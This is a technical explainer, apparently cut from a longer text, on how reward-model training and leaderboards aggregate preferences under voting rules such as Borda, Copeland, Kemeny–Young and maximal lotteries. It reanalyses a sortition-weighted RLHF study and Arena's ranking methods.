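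Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. A training method chooses weights that minimise a loss, which grows when the model's ranking differs from an annotator's. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or nearly any other convex loss in common use, violates the Pareto property on some profile. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the method to return the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it.

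Here is a small example based on their proof, with six answers and two features:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Two annotators submit the ranking P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R, and a third submits R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. Feature weights of 1 and 4 produce the majority's ranking, and weights of −1 and 0 produce the third annotator's. All three annotators prefer R′ to R, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the features weights of about 0.42 and 0.09, which puts R above R′.

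To rank R′ above R, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. The gap between Q and R would then be more than three times the gap between P and Q. But the annotators split 2–1 on both of those pairs, so the loss is lower when the two gaps are similar in size. The annotators unanimously preferred R′ to R, but the two have almost the same features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss. The fitted model therefore ranks R above R′ and matches the split preferences slightly better.

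The general proof uses the same kind of layout. It starts with three answers that two groups rank in opposite orders, adds a copy of each, and moves one copy in a direction that everyone likes but the best-fitting weights penalise. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely change those weights. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof gives the wrong weights for one group of voters but is easy to correct.

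A reward model that can give any answer any score doesn't have this problem. When every pair of answers is compared equally often, it ranks them by Borda count, which has the Pareto property. In the example, R′ gets 7 Borda points and R gets 4. The failure comes from limiting which scores the model can represent, but without that limit it couldn't score new answers.

### Rules that work with linear rewards

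Training on majority verdicts restores pairwise majority consistency but not the Pareto property. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can have the Pareto property if it uses only the majority winner of each pair. Such a rule treats a unanimous vote the same as a 51 per cent majority, so when no linear reward fits every majority, it may override a unanimous one.

Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses information about which preferences are unanimous. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that these rankings can place first, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills the remaining places in order in the same way. The rule has the Pareto property and pairwise majority consistency. If most annotators rank the same answer first, the rule ranks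 it first too, and moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. The number of linear programs to solve grows only with the square of the number of answers.

The rule, like Copeland's, fails reinforcement. A linear version of Kemeny–Young, which picks the best ranking that a linear reward can produce, satisfies reinforcement but not the Pareto property. Restricting it to rankings that respect unanimity restores the Pareto property but breaks reinforcement. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to compare methods and do not claim that their rule trains better chatbots.

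Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct answers and annotators for which the best fit violates both the Pareto property and pairwise majority consistency. They prove that the Pareto property can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models.

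These constructions use more answers as the model gets larger, and the answers must be in carefully chosen positions. The theorems therefore prove that violations are possible, but don't show how often they occur in a large reward model.

Unanimity is also rare among large groups of annotators, which limits the practical importance of the Pareto property. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. If the property is violated there, an answer can get a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic.

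Better comparison data can restore the Pareto property in cases where a bigger model may not. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. They prove that the property holds for linear rewards if the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If the lengths differ, the property can fail even when the directions are balanced. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length, but balancing the directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

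Pairwise majority consistency fails even with such ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether developers should want it in this setting. If two groups hold opposite views, a reward model with this property switches completely from one view to the other when the first group's share drops from 51 to 49 per cent. A gradual change may be more sensible.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and let each answer's score depart from the linear formula by some "slack". They use linear programming to find the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. If the total is zero, a linear reward can satisfy all of these preferences. Slack can't be applied to new answers, so they also designed a method that penalises only errors made by the linear part of the score. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of human preferences,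 this method's linear rewards violated 16.12 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. This modest improvement was measured on the rewards, not on the behaviour of a trained chatbot.

### Majority labels turn the loss into Copeland's rule

A small change to the training data can replace Borda with Copeland. When several people have judged the same pair of answers, developers can keep only the majority's verdict and count it once. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the usual Bradley–Terry loss then ranks answers by their Copeland scores, provided the reward model can give any answer any score. This happens because the fitted model ranks answers by total wins, and each win now represents a majority instead of a single vote.

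On the 13 ballots, A and B each have two wins and score 0.55, while C and D each have one win and score −0.55. The fitted model gives A a 75 per cent chance of beating D, although 11 of the 13 annotators prefer D.

A Condorcet winner wins every one of its majority labels, so developers then need a penalty on large scores to keep its score finite.

Pairwise data can support other rules too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict the share of people who prefer one answer to another can supply the input for any rule based on those shares. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young are all such rules, so developers could collect comparisons once and choose among them later. Plurality voting is not, because it requires each person's first choice, which can't be worked out from pairwise shares.

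### Why standard training may work anyway

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why RLHF has produced useful chatbots even though it fails many conditions from voting theory. Developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair, because a second opinion doubles the cost. Each pair's vote is then 1–0, so the individual label is also the majority label, and Borda and Copeland give the same ranking. If the recorded labels contain a Condorcet winner or a complete order, standard training recovers it.

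This is mathematically correct, but it concerns the labels that developers happen to record. Suppose that, for each pair, developers pick one of the 13 annotators at random to judge it. All six labels then match the group's majorities only 5 per cent of the time. Some answer wins all three of its comparisons 46 per cent of the time: B does so in 15.3 per cent of cases, D in 15.0, C in 10.9 and A in 4.5. The theorem guarantees that training will put such an answer first, but which answer it is depends mostly on chance.

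Reward models also learn from many prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 users ask nearly the same question and get versions of the same four answers, and each prompt has one label for each pair of answers. A model that treats the prompts as equivalent will pool the labels. About 85 per cent of the D–A labels will favour D, as in the full group, and the fit will move back towards the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues' explanation therefore works best when a reward model treats each prompt separately, but a useful reward model has to generalise between prompts.

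When one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young all return that ranking unchanged, so the rules can differ only when the reward model combines several people's rankings. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, reports that annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard training "largely incidental". If developers start collecting several labels per pair, they will have to choose whether to count every vote or only the majority choice for each pair.

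### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Scores can't represent a majority cycle, whichever labels they come from. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that, with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead attributes near-certain cycles to a growing number of annotators. That claim can't hold in general for a short list of answers, because with three answers and random ballots, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent as the number of voters grows.

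A language model doesn't have to choose a single ranking, because it can give different answers at different times. It can follow a lottery, which assigns each answer a probability. A lottery is maximal if an answer drawn from it gets, on average, at least half the votes against every rival. A maximal lottery always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player names an answer and scores the share of people who prefer it to the other player's.

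For the 13 ballots, the maximal lottery picks B with probability 9/11, A and D with probability 1/11 each, and never C. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, and each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's is the largest because D beats A by nine votes. The lottery ties with A on average, for example, because B loses to A by one vote but is nine times as likely to be picked as D, which beats A by nine. The lottery beats C by an average of 25/11 votes.

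If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always chooses it. Near-copies of an answer split the probability that the original would have had, so adding them does not help or harm any other answer. Maximal lotteries also satisfy reinforcement, which means that a lottery that is maximal for two separate groups is also maximal for the combined group. Rules that return a single winner without using chance can't satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet property.

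However, a maximal lottery does not divide the answers fairly. If seven people prefer A to B and six prefer B to A, with no other options, it always gives A. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should instead match such a split, for example giving an answer 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of people prefer it. This gives the minority something, but the other 40 per cent of outputs are then answers that most people like less. Matching the split may therefore be right for poems but wrong for medical advice.

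Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards such a lottery. Developers first train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. They then train the language model to beat copies of itself in these predicted comparisons, until no other policy could expect to win more than half the time against it. Because the preference model does not give each answer a single score, it can represent cycles. Hollender and Kraiczy state that the resulting policy is a maximal lottery.

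That equivalence applies to the game without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight *w*, the equilibrium multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*v*/*w*), where *v* is the answer's chance of beating the trained model. If the penalty is strong, the trained model stays close to the starting model, so *v* is close to the answer's Borda score against the starting model. Nash learning then adjusts the probabilities in Borda order, with the highest-scoring answers gaining the most relative to their starting probabilities.

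On the 13 ballots, with all answers equally likely at the start, training makes D the most likely answer when *w* is above about 0.35 and B the most likely when it is below. Even when *w* is 0.1, B has a probability of only 37 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in the maximal lottery. The strength of the penalty therefore partly determines which voting rule the method applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some of the links between these training methods and social choice as still "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

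### How much satisfaction a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much users lose when a method goes wrong, whereas conditions such as the Pareto property only show whether it can. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A user who values X more than Y by *x* picks X with probability σ(β*x*), where a larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves.

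They prove that the lowest possible distortion is about β/2 when β is large. An example shows why no method can do better. Let β be 10, and suppose 4.8 per cent of users value one answer, X, at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value X at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When X is compared with another answer, a user in the small group nearly always picks X, while a user in the large group picks the other answer only slightly more than half the time. The two groups' votes cancel, so every pair of answers splits evenly.

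X has an average value of about 0.048, and the other answers have about 0.0095. The comparisons don't reveal which answer is X, so a method can only guess, and if the list is long, it gets close to a fifth of the best possible average value. This limit applies when each user supplies only one comparison, because several from the same person could reveal the small group.

Nash learning reaches the limit. Suppose a user values the policy's answer at *t* and a rival at *s*. Plotted against *t* − *s*, the curve of σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4, and flattens further out. The user's chance of choosing the policy's answer therefore exceeds one-half by at most (β/4)*t* − *ks*, where *k* = σ(β) − 1/2. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against any rival, so the average of (β/4)*t* − *ks* over all users can't be negative. This means the rival's average value is at most β/(4*k*)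 times the policy's. When β is 10, this factor is 5.0, the same as in the example.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO do worse, with distortion of at least about β, twice the minimum, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the comparison pairs.

These are worst cases, and an average user might lose much less. Distortion also requires a common scale of value, on which one person's 1 is worth a hundred times another person's 0.01. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people has little reason to care about it, but can still object to RLHF for failing to elect Condorcet winners.

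### Tests on trained models

The case against Borda in preference training rests mostly on theorems and small examples. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes smooth losses modelled on Copeland's rule and Kemeny–Young, so that ordinary training methods can minimise them, but it tests them only on synthetic data. A smooth version of Copeland's rule has to give a 7–6 majority somewhat less weight than an 11–2 majority, which makes it a compromise between Copeland and Borda. It can therefore miss a Condorcet winner with narrow victories unless the smoothing is slight. (Any rule that does always elect a Condorcet winner also elects every option that a majority ranks first, because such an option beats all its rivals.)

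Munos and colleagues came closer to a practical comparison when they used Nash learning and RLHF to train language models to summarise texts. However, their experiment tested the training algorithms and did not use votes chosen to make Borda and maximal lotteries disagree.

No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical language models under Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young on the same human votes. Such a test would need several judgements of each pair, because Borda and Copeland have the same input when there is only one. It would also need prompts on which people hold stable, conflicting views. On prompts where most people agree, training under any of the rules would produce nearly the same model, so a null result there would be weak evidence about the contested questions that motivate this research.

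## Five aligned models ranked by six methods

Developers can also use ranking rules to compare models after training. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tests whether a language model reflects a public's values better when the people whose choices train it resemble that public. Its models were trained with sortition, the selection of people by lot, as in citizens' assemblies. The paper's first version, from February 2026, ranked five models by six methods and included the full scores.

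### Training and judging

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions. They used DPO to train four copies on PRISM, a public dataset that records people's choices between chatbot answers along with their demographic details. The copies differ in whose choices count:

- Full: 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, all with equal weight.
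- US-Rep: 9,541 comparisons from 230 raters, a subset that PRISM labels as representative of the United States.
- Hard: 5,737 comparisons from a panel of 145 raters drawn by lot. Quotas tied the panel to the US adult population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion.
- Soft: the Full data, with each rater weighted by the probability of being drawn for such a panel.

The fifth model, Base, is the original without preference training.

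The test used a constitution of 75 clauses that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. About 1,000 US adults had proposed its rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each clause, and all five models answered the resulting 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then acted as the LLM judge and ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in a new random order each time, which produced 15,000 complete ballots.

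All six methods returned the same order: Hard, US-Rep, Soft, Full, Base. The 8B scores are:

| Model | Borda average | "Copeland" | Bradley–Terry | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2.459 | 13,762 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| US-Rep | 2.118 | 3,542 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Soft | 2.006 | 167 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Full | 1.930 | −2,113 | −0.070 | 0.026 |
| Base | 1.488 | −15,358 | −0.432 | −0.584 |

Kemeny–Young and Mallows return an order without a score for each model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and got the same order. Soft's lead over Full in average Borda points grew with model size, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076. This is weak evidence of a trend because there was only one model at each size.

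### Six methods, three calculations

Several of the six methods could hardly have disagreed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of rule made no difference. The study does not report this, but arithmetic on its tables shows it.

The clearest case is the "Copeland" column. Under Copeland's rule, a model facing four opponents can score at most 4. Even finding the majority winner on each question separately and adding up the results would give at most 12,000, but Hard has 13,762. The column must therefore count individual wins and losses, a method also called "Copeland".

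A model's wins minus losses are its total margin, which follows from its Borda score. Over 15,000 ballots, it should be 15,000 × (2 × Borda average − 4):

| Model | Calculated from the Borda average | "Copeland" score in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 13,770 | 13,762 |
| US-Rep | 3,540 | 3,542 |
| Soft | 180 | 167 |
| Full | −2,100 | −2,113 |
| Base | −15,360 | −15,358 |

These totals are off by at most 13, and rounding the averages to three decimals can shift them by up to 15. The same formula reproduces the "Copeland" scores for the two smaller sizes. The column is the Borda count on another scale, so it adds no evidence beyond that count.

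Bradley–Terry is closely related to Borda here too. The researchers fitted it to 30,000 pairwise preferences, or 3,000 for each of the ten pairs of models, which matches one majority verdict per question from the judge's five rankings. Because every pair was compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins. Borda also adds up wins over the same questions, but it counts all the individual ballots instead of majority verdicts, so the two orders could differ in a very close contest.

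The Mallows model gives the same ranking as Kemeny–Young because its most likely centre is the Kemeny ranking. The researchers found that centre by trying all 120 possible orders.

Plackett–Luce is a separate calculation that, with five options of nearly equal strength, gives the step from last place to fourth four times as much weight as the step from second to first. It places Base much further behind than Bradley–Terry does, and US-Rep, Soft and Full closer together, which suggests that Base often came last. Its agreement is informative because it could have changed the order of the models in the middle.

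The six methods therefore amount to about three: adding up wins, minimising disagreements, and fitting Plackett–Luce. None of them is Copeland's rule, and the study reports only three of the ten pairwise win rates, too few to calculate a majority-based Copeland ranking. If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, that ranking would match the Kemeny ranking.

### A weak consensus, measured many times

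The study reports a Mallows φ of 0.219. In the usual notation, this would be strong agreement. For φ below 1, *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* gives the average number of pairs on which a ballot disagrees with the centre as

*m*φ/(1 − φ) − Σ *i*φ^*i*/(1 − φ^*i*), where *i* runs from 1 to *m*.

With five models and φ = 0.219, a ballot would disagree with the central ranking on an average of 0.98 of the ten pairs. The study's win rates rule this out. Hard beats US-Rep in 57.6 per cent of comparisons, Hard beats Full in 61.8 per cent, and Soft beats Full in 52.0 per cent. The minorities on these three pairs alone average 1.29 disagreements per ballot.

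The value 0.219 makes sense as a decay rate θ, which gives φ = exp(−0.219), or about 0.80. The average ballot then disagrees with the consensus on 4.1 of the ten pairs, compared with 5 for random ballots. About 2 per cent of ballots would match the consensus exactly, compared with 40 per cent if φ were 0.219.

The reported log-likelihood of −14,107 for ballots held out from the fit also supports the decay-rate reading. If the researchers held out a fifth of the ballots, a common choice, the figure should be about −14,070 under that reading and about −7,230 under the other. On the same assumption, random guessing would give −14,362, so the fitted model makes a typical held-out ballot only about 9 per cent more probable than random guessing does.

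The consensus is nevertheless stable. The researchers tested it with a bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the existing ballots, with repeats allowed, to see how much the result varies. The Kemeny ranking was the same in all 1,000 resamples. With 15,000 ballots, even a small average preference shows up very clearly, but it is still small. For someone choosing between Soft and Full, the useful figure is the 52.0 per cent win rate, which means that Soft gives the better answer only slightly more than half the time.

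Most of the variation comes from differences between the questions rather than inconsistency in the judge. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings of the same answers had an average Kendall correlation of 0.776, so two of them disagreed on about 1.1 of the ten model pairs on average. Two ballots on different questions would disagree on almost five. The Hard model often loses to the other models, even though it has the best average.

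### Repeated judgements

The bootstrap for the Borda scores resampled the 15,000 ballots as if they were independent, but they are closer to 3,000 questions measured five times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling several answers to the same question violates the assumption of independent draws. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, standard errors that accounted for the grouping were three times as large as those that ignored it.

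The researchers calculated intervals for the pairwise win rates by resampling whole questions, which handles the repeats correctly. Soft's win rate against Full has an interval of 50.6 to 53.4 per cent. All three win-rate intervals are about twice as wide as 15,000 independent votes would give. If the Borda intervals are also doubled, those of Soft and Full overlap slightly, but the other models remain clearly separated. Since the interval for Soft's win rate against Full excludes 50 per cent, the repeats alone do not overturn Soft's lead.

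Results for questions on the same clause may also be correlated. If the 75 clauses are treated as a sample of the principles that the public might support, a correlation of only about 0.03 would widen Soft's interval enough to include 50 per cent. The correlation matters much less if the constitution itself is the target, because the test already covers every clause.

New questions would reduce the uncertainty more than further rankings of the same answers, which would help little. Miller shows that repeated sampling removes only the variation within each question, and GPT-5.2 is already fairly consistent on each question.

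### One panel and one judge

Hard's large lead is more difficult to interpret than Soft's small one because it comes from a single panel of 145 raters. The bootstrap doesn't measure how much the result would change with another panel of the same size, which could meet the same quotas but contain people with different opinions.

A proof in the study makes this concern more serious. Hard's training objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals Soft's, because a rater with a 10 per cent chance of being drawn contributes to 10 per cent of panels on average, and Soft weights that rater in the same proportion. Yet Hard leads Soft by 0.453 Borda points, about six times Soft's lead over Full. Better representation on average can't explain that gap, since both methods aim at the same demographic balance. The particular raters drawn, or the effects of training on a much smaller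 dataset, are more likely explanations.

The researchers suggest that the lottery covers rare combinations of attributes better because it makes the lowest selection probabilities as high as the quotas allow. That might help explain why Hard beats US-Rep, but it does not explain why Hard beats Soft, which uses the same probabilities.

The models with smaller datasets also went through their data more times, because every model received 3,538 updates. That was equivalent to two passes for Full, about 20 for Hard and about 12 for US-Rep. Training moved Hard's parameters about 15 per cent further from the starting model than Full's, and US-Rep's about 21 per cent further.

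To check whether these larger changes produced the ranking, the researchers retrained Hard for 2,200 steps and US-Rep for 2,100, so that both changed about as much as Full and Soft. The order stayed the same, and Hard's lead over US-Rep fell only from 0.341 to 0.315. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that Hard won because it changed more. But even the shortened training went through Hard's data about 12 times. The first version doesn't include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would help separate the effect of representation from that of a small dataset.

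Soft and Full use nearly the same comparisons, so the difference between their results is easier to interpret, but they differ in more than demographic weights. Soft averages each rater's comparisons before applying the weight, so people who rated many answers don't get extra influence. Full counts every comparison equally. This difference could explain part of Soft's small lead.

The quotas make the Hard panel resemble US adults on seven attributes, but only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM from the United States. The constitution used for the test, however, came from Americans.

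GPT-5.2 gives similar verdicts when asked again, but this doesn't show that the American public would agree with them. It also wrote the questions, so a blind spot could affect both the questions and the judging. The researchers checked for two common biases, position and length. An answer's position had little effect on its rank. Longer answers won 53.7 per cent of comparisons, a larger advantage than Soft's 52.0 per cent win rate over Full. But even if length caused all of the longer answers' advantage, Soft's answers would have to be longer than Full's about 77 per cent of the time to explain its win rate.

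The later version of *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tests other panel sizes, rater weightings and a second preference dataset, and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". Hard gives the strongest result on PRISM, but Soft is more competitive when restricting the data to a panel discards much higher-quality comparisons. Hard's first place is therefore weaker evidence that sortition has a general advantage.

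### Data that would have split the methods

A fairly small change in the results would have made Borda and Kemeny–Young produce different rankings. If Full's share of ballots won against Base had been 8 percentage points higher, with every other pairwise result unchanged, Full's Borda average would have risen from 1.930 to 2.010, just above Soft's 2.006. Kemeny–Young would still have ranked Soft above Full, because the change only strengthens a majority already reflected in the Kemeny–Young ranking.

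The "Copeland" column would change along with Borda, and Mallows would stay with Kemeny–Young. Bradley–Terry would probably agree with Borda if the majority results on each question shifted similarly. Three methods would then favor Full and two would favor Soft, with Plackett–Luce still to be calculated, but this count would mostly reflect how many versions of each rule the researchers had included.

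A majority cycle could have made Copeland's ranking differ from the others. This would require systematic disagreement, as in the 13 ballots. For example, one group of clauses might reward cautious answers, another direct answers and a third detailed ones, with each group favouring a different order of the models. Random variation around a single order would average out over 3,000 questions. Ranking the models separately on each clause would be a more demanding test than pooling all the questions, because each ranking would rest on only 40 questions and the patterns of different clauses could not cancel out.

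Bradley–Terry and Borda could have ranked the models differently if GPT-5.2 had instead compared two answers at a time, with some pairs appearing far more often than others.

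## Public leaderboards and benchmark suites under different rules

Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects uneven comparisons of this kind. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, used Bradley–Terry to turn the votes into a ranking. Arena's *FAQ* still names Bradley–Terry as the rating system.

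### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena more often shows the pairs of models whose votes should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that the published method corrects for this by dividing each vote by the probability of drawing its pair.

With enough votes, every pair then has the same total weight, so the fitted order is the Borda ranking of Arena's voters. Without the weights, the order could depend on which pairs Arena showed, as it did when the A–D votes were missing.

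The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four rating systems, in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, while Elo and a method based on Markov chains depended heavily on their settings. Arena's weights address uneven pairs, but a model with 500 votes still has a standard error about ten times as large as one with 50,000.

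Arena also controls for style by modeling the log-odds that X beats Y as *u*(X) − *u*(Y) plus terms for differences in length and formatting. The strengths *u* then estimate how often people would prefer X to Y if both answers had the same length and formatting. This treats length as a distraction, although some readers may want a longer answer because it contains more.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned the search leaderboard to the plain model in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. The fit for text, vision, search and document votes now has a term for each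 bias. With such terms, the ranking is no longer exactly a Borda count of the raw votes.

Since November 2025, Arena has reported a rank spread beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their confidence intervals don't. For example, if three models have intervals of 1500–1510, 1492–1504 and 1488–1495, their rank spreads are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, so the first and third count as tied.

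No aggregation rule can correct for results that developers choose not to publish. Bakshi and colleagues cite research that documents uneven sampling and private testing on Arena. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Arena replies that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. If it tested a model anonymously before release, it also labels the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Waiting for new votes helps only if they can outweigh the votes that led the developer to select the model.

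Some of Arena's rankings no longer need a new human vote for each comparison. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. If developers fit those reward models in the standard way, fitting them already combined people's preferences by something close to a Borda count, before AutoEvals ranked any models.

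### Users whom a single ranking leaves out

A model can have a high Borda score even when a large group of users is dissatisfied with it. Haghtalab and colleagues compare two populations that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60 per cent of users submit abcdef and 40 per cent submit the reverse. In the second, ten equal-sized groups each submit a different ranking, all with f fourth. In both, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60–40, so Bradley–Terry returns abcdef both times.

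Suppose users try the top three models. Everyone in the second population finds a favourite among them, but 40 per cent of the first population find only the three models they like least. Copeland and Kemeny–Young also return abcdef for both populations, since they too depend only on pairwise counts. To tell the populations apart, a method needs data on which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A top *k* passes if no more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to all *k* of its members, and a ranking passes if its top *k* passes for every *k*. In the first population, 40 per cent of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the 33 per cent limit for a top three. The excluded group is also twice the 20 per cent limit for a top five. If f moves up to second place, the ranking passes for every *k*.

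The 13 ballots show that Bradley–Terry doesn't always fail this test, and that switching to a majority rule may not help:

| Method | Ranking | Largest group that prefers one outsider to the top two (limit 50%) | Same for the top three (limit 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, balanced Bradley–Terry | DBCA | 5 of 13 prefer C (38%) | 2 of 13 prefer A (15%) |
| Kemeny–Young | BCDA | 7 of 13 prefer A (54%) | 2 of 13 prefer A (15%) |
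| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | 6 of 13 prefer D (46%) | 5 of 13 prefer whichever of C and D is left out (38%) |

Kemeny–Young fails at the top two and Copeland at the top three. Borda passes, though partly by luck, because its ranking starts with one option from each of the two large blocs.

To find a group of models that passes approximately, Haghtalab and colleagues first fill about half the places with models that suit many users. They then fill about half of the remaining places by considering only the users badly served by the first choices, and so on. Each round uses a lottery over possible groups of models. A user counts as well served if the best model for them in the chosen group is at least as good as the best in a group drawn from the lottery, in at least about a quarter of draws. A second procedure uses this one to build a complete ranking.

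The guarantee is loose because it allows the excluded share to be about 16 times the limit. For a top 20, up to 80 per cent of users could prefer the same outsider to all 20 models, and for a top 16 or shorter, the guarantee rules out nothing. The method did better than its guarantee in synthetic and partly synthetic experiments based on Arena data, where the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes failed the test.

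The method also needs more than a single vote from each user. The number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to *k*, so Arena would have to ask the same people many linked questions. Putting f second helps someone who plans to try several models, but it would mislead anyone who reads the list as an order of general quality, because 60 per cent of users rank f last.

### Votes split by language and task

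Another approach is to publish several rankings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, studied about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that votes divide much more by language than by type of task. When only one language family's votes counted, the global top five moved 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4 ranked last of the 52 for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

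The main evidence Moondra and colleagues give for factions among voters is that most decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same pair of models goes the other way. They give the share both as nearly two-thirds and as 72.28 per cent. This is poor evidence of factions, because votes also cancel when one model has a clear lead. If a pair splits 64–36, the 36 minority votes cancel 36 of the majority's, which is 72 per cent of the total. Voters with identical tastes would produce the same split if each preferred the better model 64 per cent of the time.

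Moondra and colleagues also describe the top 50 models on Arena's website as statistically indistinguishable, because the first would beat the fiftieth only 53 per cent of the time. They calculate this from a gap of 50 Elo points, but their own formula gives 57 per cent for that gap. Even a lead as small as 53 per cent can be statistically distinguishable, since about 1,100 decisive votes on one pair are enough to tell it from an even contest.

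Fitting Bradley–Terry to one language or language family at a time made the spread between the highest and lowest scores about a hundred times as large. Random groups of votes produced much smaller spreads, which suggests that language matters. But a spread of even 2,000 Elo points would mean odds of 100,000 to 1 that readers prefer the top model to the bottom one, which is implausible for any group of readers. Spreads this large are more likely when some models won or lost nearly all of a handful of votes. The analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, although ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 independent strengths.

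Moondra and colleagues then look for a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. A greedy method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered over 96 per cent of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21 per cent.

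This standard is hard for one ranking to meet but easy for several together, because the analyst can pick the best ranking after seeing each vote. For example, a ranking with widely spaced strengths and its reverse would together cover every vote, regardless of what people preferred. A more convincing test would be to choose a ranking based on the language of the prompt, then use it to predict votes that were not used to fit the rankings.

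Arena already publishes separate rankings, including eight for occupational fields and one for the 5.5 per cent of prompts that it classifies as expert-level. Each split makes the voters in each group more alike but leaves fewer votes for ranking the models. People in the same group, such as those who write in the same language, still share one ranking even if they want different things.

### Near-copies on the leaderboard

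Related models test Bradley–Terry in another way, because a single strength has to describe a model's results against both its relatives and its rivals. Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect on 1.8 million Arena votes by multiplying the difference in strength by a factor *k*:

log-odds that X beats Y = *k*(*u*(X) − *u*(Y)).

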